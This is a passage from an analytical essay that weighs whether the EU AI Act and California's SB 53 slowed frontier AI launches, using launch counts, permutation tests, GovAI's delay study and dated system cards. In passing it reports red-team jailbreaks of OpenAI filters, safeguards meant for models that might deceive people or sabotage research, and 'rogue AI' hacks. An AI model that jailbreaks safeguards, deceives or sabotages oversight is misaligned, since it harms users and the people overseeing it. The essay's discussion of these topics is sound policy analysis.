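The interval is again calculated as if launches were independent, but launches from the same lab share a strategy, a budget and a supply of chips, so the sample is effectively ten labs. Roth and colleagues warn that standard methods can perform poorly with so few units, and list permutation tests among the alternatives.

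A permutation test measures how often an arbitrary division of the labs would produce a gap as large as the real one. The five US labs together gained 3 launch days and the five Chinese labs gained 15, a difference of 12. There are 252 ways to divide ten labs into two labelled groups of five, and in 52 of them (21%) the gap is at least 12 in either direction. For the EU date, the share is 41%. Neither result is unusual enough to suggest that the groups really differed, let alone that a law caused a difference.

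### Why the Chinese labs are a poor equivalent of Britain

Part of the Chinese increase probably comes from changes in what Epoch recorded. Z.ai and MiniMax have no entries in the first year, but Z.ai was not new. The same table includes ChatGLM2-6B, an earlier model from its line, dated June 2023. The table also omits GLM-4.5, which Z.ai released in late July 2025, just before the EU duties applied.

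Epoch AI's selection rules make such gaps likely. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a score. Epoch AI gives priority to leading releases from the main labs and, outside the United States, looks for the best models rather than all of them. As Chinese models approached the frontier, more of them would have qualified. The index has also grown since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which described nearly 40 benchmarks and called coverage of smaller models "spottier". Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and scores for 264 models.

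Adding about 12 missing launches to the first year would lower the Chinese ratio from 2.6 to 1.2 and eliminate the apparent drag. That is a lot of omissions, but two of the five labs have no first-year entries. Not all the gaps fall in the first year. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* compares that model with another DeepSeek release from 21 August 2025, which the September table also lacks. Adding that release and GLM-4.5 would change the totals to 11 and 27 and the ratio of ratios to 0.49. Treating the Qwen2.5 models from consecutive days in September 2024 as one launch would lower the original estimate to 0.42. The dates seem reliable, since DeepSeek's own log gives the same ones for V3.2-Exp, V3.2 and V4.

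Better coverage would not make the trends parallel. In the year to 1 August 2024, before either law, the five Chinese labs had 8 launch days in Epoch's table, including three for models with no listed organisation. Over the following year, their count grew by 25%, from 8 to 10, while the US labs' count grew by 76%, from 17 to 30. Applying difference-in-differences to that earlier change gives a ratio of 1.41, as though something had sped up the US labs in August 2024. Groups that diverged this much without a law could easily diverge again without one. This weakens the argument, which a critic of the EU duties might make, that the US labs were pulling ahead until the duties applied and then fell behind. The counts are also too small to establish the earlier pattern firmly, since the interval around 1.41 runs from 0.47 to 4.26.

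Chinese labs may have made the same one-time move to frequent updates as US labs, but later. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. Combined releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot grew by a factor of 1.80 in the first year of the EU duties, close to the US labs' 1.76 in the year before. The match could be a coincidence, but this difference in timing could explain most of the gap without the laws.

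US and Chinese labs also differed in chip supply. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes American labs as having an advantage in computing power, and finds that open collaboration is helping Chinese labs iterate faster. That collaboration would make the US labs look slower. The chip shortage could instead delay Chinese releases and hide any slowdown the laws caused at the US labs. When DeepSeek had gone 10 or 11 months without a major release, Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* suggested that a switch from Nvidia to Huawei chips had kept its team busy. Raschka believed DeepSeek had since switched back.

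The Chinese labs are also partly exposed to the European rules, because the AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Most of the Chinese models from late 2025 with published compute estimates used too little training compute to fall under the systemic-risk duties, but the Act's lower tier of duties still applies to them.

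If the duties prevent 10% of launches in the US group and 5% in the Chinese group, the ratio of ratios is 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. The analyst would then estimate a reduction of about 5%, about half the true reduction in the US group. The two groups may also differ less in paperwork than in legal duties. DeepSeek's *Transparency* lists technical reports and model cards for its releases, and these documents overlap with what the US labs publish.

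Spillovers between the groups could bias the estimate in either direction. If the laws slowed US labs, Chinese labs might release models more often to win US labs' customers, which would make the estimated slowdown too large. Chinese labs might also slow down because they had fewer new US models to learn from, which would make the estimate too small.

The Chinese comparison's figure of 0.46 is almost the same as the drug study's 0.48, but it is much weaker evidence because it has large biases in both directions. In the drug study, the known biases all made the law look less harmful, so its estimate was a lower bound on the harm.

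### Developers below the thresholds

Comparing with smaller Western developers avoids some of these problems because they buy similar chips and sell to similar customers, but Epoch's table includes very few of their models.

Mistral is a French provider, so it cannot serve as an unexposed group for the EU date. The table records four Mistral launch days in the year before the EU duties applied and one in the year after. At least part of this fall comes from another gap in the data, though it could be mistaken for the damage that critics predicted. The table has no Mistral release between June 2025 and April 2026, but Open Future was already looking for training summaries for new Mistral models in December 2025.

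US developers outside the main five had three launch days in the first year (Prime Intellect, Amazon and Microsoft) and two in the second (Nvidia and Thinking Machines). No company appears in both years, so the comparison can't show whether any of them changed pace. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have revenues far above SB 53's $500 million threshold, so they fall outside the law only if their models stay below its compute threshold.

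For the SB 53 dates, Mistral and these US developers together had three launch days from 1 January to 13 August in each of 2025 and 2026. Using them as the comparison group gives a ratio of ratios of 1.13, with an interval from 0.21 to 6.2. Because that interval covers anything from about an 80% fall to a sixfold rise, the comparison can't show whether the law had an effect.

More complete data would still leave a selection problem. Fast-growing developers are likely to cross a threshold and leave the unexposed group, so those that remain will tend to be growing slowly. That would make the exposed labs look faster by comparison than they should and hide any slowdown caused by the laws.

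### The same model in different markets

Comparing markets instead of developers removes most of these difficulties. When a lab releases one model in several markets, the chips, staff and training methods behind it are the same in each. If European customers get the model 30 days after American ones, for example, faster coding agents cannot explain the delay.

The most complete study of this kind is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. For each release, the researchers checked whether the EU and the UK got the model later than the United States, or not at all, and if so, used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

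Of 375 releases, labs delayed or withheld 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The study reports 68 cases in total, which is close to the sum of about 41 in the EU and 26 in the UK, so a model that a lab held back in both places seems to count twice.

The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%. Most of the regulatory problems came from data protection law, especially regarding the use of personal data for training. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or an unfinished product.

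Comparing the UK with the EU helps separate the effect of a law's wording from the effect of its enforcement. The UK's data protection rules are broadly similar to the EU's, but its rate of delays was lower. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to clarify how the rules applied to language models. If that is right, uncertainty about a rule can delay a launch that the same rule, once clarified, would not. This supports the complaint companies made in 2025 about vague AI laws, though the evidence comes from data protection law.

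The delays rarely affected the model that led Epoch's index at the time. The UK never waited for a leading model, and the EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. EU developers could use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans, so a dataset that recorded only API release dates would show no delay.

### What the study says about the AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused a delay or a non-release. Euronews (2026) attributed the entire 11% to data protection rules, although GovAI found other causes for some cases. Euronews also reported that companies increasingly blame EU rules for late products, naming the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act or data protection law (the GDPR) depending on the product. Figueiredo (2026) summed up GovAI's finding more accurately in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in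 Europe*.

Only the last ten months of the study's eight years fall under the EU duties, so most of its data cannot be used to judge the AI Act's effects. The study also ends before the Commission could impose fines. Its most relevant result is that from January to May 2026, while the EU duties applied, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in the EU or the UK. This closed the gap between the EU and the UK, where the Act does not apply. If the Act were holding back European launches, the EU should have fallen behind the UK.

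GovAI's finding of no European delays in those five months is the best evidence so far against Meta's and Google's predictions that the rules would slow deployment in Europe, but it covers only a few launches. By Epoch's dates, the four companies had 14 launch days in that period. If each launch day had an 11% chance of a European delay, the chance of seeing none would be 0.89^14, or about 20%. GovAI counts individual models rather than launch days, so its sample is probably larger, which would make the absence of delays somewhat harder to explain by luck.

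Delays were also becoming less common before 2026. GovAI suggests that the companies had built better compliance teams, had more commercial reason to launch widely, and better understood what data protection regulators wanted. The AI Act could have caused a few delays while these changes prevented more.

Restricted releases, such as those of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, are a separate matter. European companies without access had to wait, but so did most American companies. GovAI concludes that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation, and the June order on Claude Fable 5 supports that view.

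### Delays that every market shares

A comparison between markets can measure only the difference in delay between them. Suppose a model is ready on day 0. The lab needs 5 days for documents that it wants to finish before launching anywhere, and another 10 days for documents that only the EU requires. If it launches in the United States first, Americans get the model on day 5 and Europeans get it on day 15. Comparing the two dates gives a 10-day delay and misses the first 5 days, which delayed both launches.

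If the lab prefers a single worldwide launch, everyone gets the model on day 15. The regional gap is zero, even though the European rules have delayed the model by 10 days for American customers too. If a lab used to launch late in Europe and now holds back every market until the European documents are ready, its regional gap would disappear, which would look like an improvement in the data.

There is no evidence that labs did this in early 2026, but simultaneous launches cannot rule it out. Labs have reasons to avoid staggered launches, which split publicity and give European customers time to try a rival's model.

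SB 53 is even harder to study this way. A lab could in theory launch in the other 49 states while it finished its California transparency report, but for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that would mean excluding their home state. If a lab instead delays the launch everywhere, customers in Texas, London and Paris wait as long as those in California, so comparing markets would not reveal the delay. An analyst would need to know when the model was ready and what the lab did between then and the launch.

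## Looking for a delay inside single releases

Detecting a one-week delay from launch counts would take decades of data, but a single lab's internal schedule could reveal one. If the lab's records showed that it held a finished model for seven days so that lawyers could check the transparency report, they would show that SB 53 delayed that launch, regardless of changes in chip supply, competition or revenue. This evidence would need no comparison group, though one case would not give the average delay across labs.

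### From the end of training to launch

After pretraining, a lab trains the model further and tests successive versions of it, called checkpoints. Lab staff measure dangerous abilities, and outside testers may get access to a near-final version. Engineers build safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, and fix weaknesses that the tests expose. The lab writes the system card, senior staff approve the launch, and customers get the model, sometimes in stages.

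These steps overlap and affect one another. Before GPT-5's release, two outside groups spent two weeks testing whether instructions hidden in outside material could hijack ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, they reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI updated some safeguards before launch. In 2026 OpenAI said that limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods had revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. A lab that finds such behaviour has a reason to delay release even if no law applies.

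A legal duty delays the launch only if the work it requires finishes after everything else. If R is the day the lab would otherwise have been ready and L is the day it finishes the legally required work, then

delay = max(0, L − R)

Here is an invented schedule, counted in days from the end of pretraining:

| Work | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 0 | 30 |
| Internal tests | 15 | 40 |
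| Outside tests | 28 | 42 |
| Safeguards | 10 | 50 |
| System card, as the lab would write it without a law | 36 | 46 |

If approval takes two more days, the model launches on day 52. Suppose a law adds three days of drafting and legal checks to the system card. The card is then finished on day 49, but the safeguards still finish last, so the launch date doesn't change. If the law adds seven days, the card is finished on day 53 and the launch is delayed by three days.

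Now suppose the safeguards were ready on day 44. The card would have been the last thing finished even without the law, so the same seven days of extra work would delay the launch by the full seven days. Two labs can therefore do identical paperwork and have different delays. To measure the delay, an outsider needs both L and R, and labs usually publish neither. A system card dated on launch day shows only that the lab had finished the card by then.

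### What labs did before the laws

Most of the large labs already had safety frameworks. Anthropic's dates from 2023. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, followed by Google in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a finished version on 20 August, 18 days after the EU duties began to apply.

Their launch documents were less consistent. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that month, weeks after customers had started using the model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its card 42 days later.

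| Duty | Practice before the duty applied | What the duty adds before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta; draft at xAI | Little, unless the framework promises work that the lab would otherwise skip |
| Report at launch | Usual at OpenAI and Anthropic; sometimes late at Google and xAI | A firm deadline and legal checks |
| Account of outside evaluators' role | OpenAI had used outside testers since GPT-4 | A description, but no duty to use outside testers |
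| EU summary of training content | No common format | New drafting |
| Incident reports | No common deadline | Nothing, unless an incident happens before launch |

xAI's practice changed most clearly around the European date. Its next model, Grok 4 Fast, had a card on launch day, 19 September 2025. The EU duties may have contributed, but xAI had already promised a framework, and other labs' researchers had criticised it for launching Grok 4 without a card. Nor does the earlier 42-day gap mean that publishing on time costs xAI 42 days per launch, since a lab with a deadline can start writing sooner.

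SB 53 mostly changed the legal status of what Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic published a new Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called it the first major AI company to detail its plans for the law. Its next launch came 48 days later, so the framework cannot have been the final step holding up that launch. Anthropic says that much of the framework grew out of practices it had followed for years. It keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy, where it can make commitments beyond those in its SB 53 framework.

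SB 53 leaves most of the testing schedule to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. A year after the law passed, the paper still treated how detailed a framework should be as one of California's important choices. A lab under time pressure can therefore shorten a test that its framework doesn't promise and report that it did less.

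### Three launches in dated documents

OpenAI has the most complete public paper trail, with a launch soon after each legal date and another late in 2026.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 7 August 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 3 September 2026 for selected organisations; other customers later |
| System card | 7 August 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| SB 53 transparency report | Not yet required | Due at launch; the system card can serve | Due at deployment; the system card can serve |
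| Separate METR report | 7 August 2025 | None listed | None listed |
| Known later changes to the card | New section on 24 April 2026 | None | Changes on 9 September 2026 |

GPT-5 came out five days after the EU duties began, but most of its testing must have started earlier. Microsoft's testers spent several weeks on different checkpoints, and more than 400 outside testers and experts contributed over 5,000 hours in all. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given outside evaluators more access than usual, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI answered a new checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

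GPT-5's launch did not wait for the public summary of training content that EU law requires. Researchers who looked for the summary in December 2025, four months after the launch, found nothing meaningful. The technical documentation for the AI Office could have taken longer than other work, but it isn't public, so outsiders can't check its dates.

METR's report on GPT-5 also appeared on launch day, but METR may have finished days or weeks before it was allowed to publish. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside testers to get written approval before publishing and treat unreleased models as confidential. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists launch-day reports for o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3, all before either law applied, so this timing is not a response to the laws.

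GPT-5.3-Codex launched 35 days after SB 53 took effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking a filter meant to block dangerous hacking requests. They started in December with GPT-5.2 and finished in January with GPT-5.2-Codex, so this part of the testing did not have to wait for the new model. But the security company Irregular and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested near-final versions of the new model, and US and British government institutes had early access.

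The results did not stop the launch either. Testers submitted 21 attempts at a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the filter on every prompt in a set. Six worked completely and 14 partly. OpenAI judged that these were "not blocking" given its other safeguards, and promised to fix them. The British institute took about ten hours to build its own universal jailbreak. Tests like these take time to run, but they delay a release further only if the lab waits for a repair.

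On 7 August, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking ability. The first customers, a restricted group of organisations, got the model 27 days later, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. Waiting for the card therefore cannot explain why ordinary subscribers got the model later than those organisations.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI clarified how it had tested Astra's alignment and expanded its account of the tests' limitations, so it evidently had not waited to finalize every passage before publishing. The change log also matters to anyone who uses system cards as evidence, because the current text may be fuller than the launch version. For example, GPT-5's card gained its section on monitoring the model's reasoning 260 days after the model came out.

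OpenAI also says it uses significant computing power to monitor all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for misaligned behaviour. This monitoring continues after the launch and is not evidence of time spent on a transparency report.

### Did testing take longer?

If the laws slowed launches by requiring more testing, testers should have had more time after the laws applied. Most of the available accounts suggest they had less. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that GPT-4 underwent six months of safety testing, while testers had only days with o3. Since o3 launched in April 2025, the decline began before either law applied.

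GPT-5 seems to have been a partial exception, but the improvement didn't last everywhere. In July 2026, testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they had far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several organisations often had to share one connection to a model, with limits on how much each could use it, so they could do less testing in the time they had. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that companies give access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

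Testing and launch dates conflicted for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the final safeguards blocked every verified serious hacking jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute was unable to verify the final configuration. OpenAI launched the model without that verification, and no law required it to wait.

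None of this gives a reliable trend in total testing time. The 5,000 hours of testing for GPT-5 covered many kinds of risk, while the 3,526 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex covered one filter, so the lower figure doesn't show that testing shrank. Internal testing may have grown while outside access fell. A critic could argue that legal paperwork takes up time that outside testers once had, though the testers blamed the pace of development, the cost of computing and their dependence on the companies' goodwill. Some evaluators would rather test models during training, since a dangerous model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. That would also move their work away from the launch date.

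### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent dispute over SB 53 concerned a promise in OpenAI's own framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" hacking ability. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself deceived people or sabotaged research. It alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without them and had broken California law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

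OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring these safeguards only when a model combines high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify the intended meaning.

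The critics had two fair replies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified it before launching. OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, which makes its finding less certain. But the lack of a robust test doesn't prove that the safeguards were required. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation remained unconfirmed.

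Who was right matters less for the question of speed, because OpenAI did not hold the model back to add the disputed safeguards in either case. Either the duty did not apply, as OpenAI read its framework, or it did apply, as the Midas Project read it, and OpenAI launched anyway. The system card included the note about ambiguity on launch day, so the company knew about the problem and chose to explain its reading instead of waiting.

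The law may still have added some time. Lawyers might have spent days on that note, and the threat of penalties might make OpenAI check its next framework more carefully. But a lab can also revise its framework, which is easier than building new safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made a similar point when he called the law's floor low. He said it requires a company to choose a safety plan, be honest about it and change it when necessary. A company that can change its own plan this easily is unlikely to hold back a flagship model for months to comply.

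Another limit of SB 53 is its reporting threshold, which California said the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If so, a duty to report the attack cannot have caused OpenAI's two-week training pause, though concern about future rules may have contributed.

### What would prove that a law caused a delay

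Four kinds of direct evidence would be useful, and they differ in how easily a company can shape them.

| Evidence | What would be convincing | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | A lab names the duty, the model and the number of days lost | Complaints about European rules, but no such account for the transparency duties |
| Internal schedule | Every other task is finished while the required document is not | No known example |
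| Correspondence with a regulator | A lab postpones a launch while it waits for an answer about a disclosure duty | No known example |
| Staff or tester testimony | Someone involved describes a ready model waiting for legal work | Testers describe shorter access, not launches held for paperwork |

In October 2024, OpenAI launched ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in Britain but not in the EU. Taylor Wessing (2024) noted reports that the company attributed this to the AI Act, and the press pointed to the Act's ban on certain systems that infer people's emotions. The ban did not apply until February 2025, so a coming rule may have affected a launch months in advance. But the ban restricts what a product may do, which is a much stronger reason to withhold the product than a duty to describe it.

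In August 2026, OpenAI gave another cause for its delays. It said that meeting its own higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. On 29 September, Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) again gave security as the reason for a postponement. These accounts show that a lab will admit to losing time, but they are weaker evidence about why, because a company gains more credit for its own caution than for obeying a rule.

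Companies on every side have an interest in what they say about these laws. A company that wants lighter regulation benefits from blaming a law for a late product, especially one that was unfinished anyway. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, has a commercial reason to like the law, because it stops rivals from quietly dropping safety practices that Anthropic already pays for.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September 2026 and called for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let labs coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that much of this had already become law in Europe in August 2025, which Amodei did not mention. He may have left out the European rules because he was addressing an American audience or wanted rules of a different kind, so his silence doesn't show that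 they had no effect on Anthropic.

Small delays are also easy to miss. If a report takes three extra days while engineers are still fixing a safeguard, nobody may know whether the report delayed the release. A lab that did notice a delay might keep quiet to avoid a dispute with the regulator that could later fine it.

The absence of complaints from labs is moderately good evidence that SB 53 doesn't delay launches long enough to anger customers and investors, but almost no evidence against a few days of extra legal review. A calculation with invented probabilities shows the difference. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that SB 53 adds a few days to each launch or adds nothing. If labs would stay silent about a few days' delay 90% of the time, and always stay silent when there is no delay, their silence lowers the probability of a delay from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or 47%. If the possible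 delay is instead a month, and labs would stay silent about it only 30% of the time, their silence lowers the probability from 50% to 0.3/1.3, or 23%.
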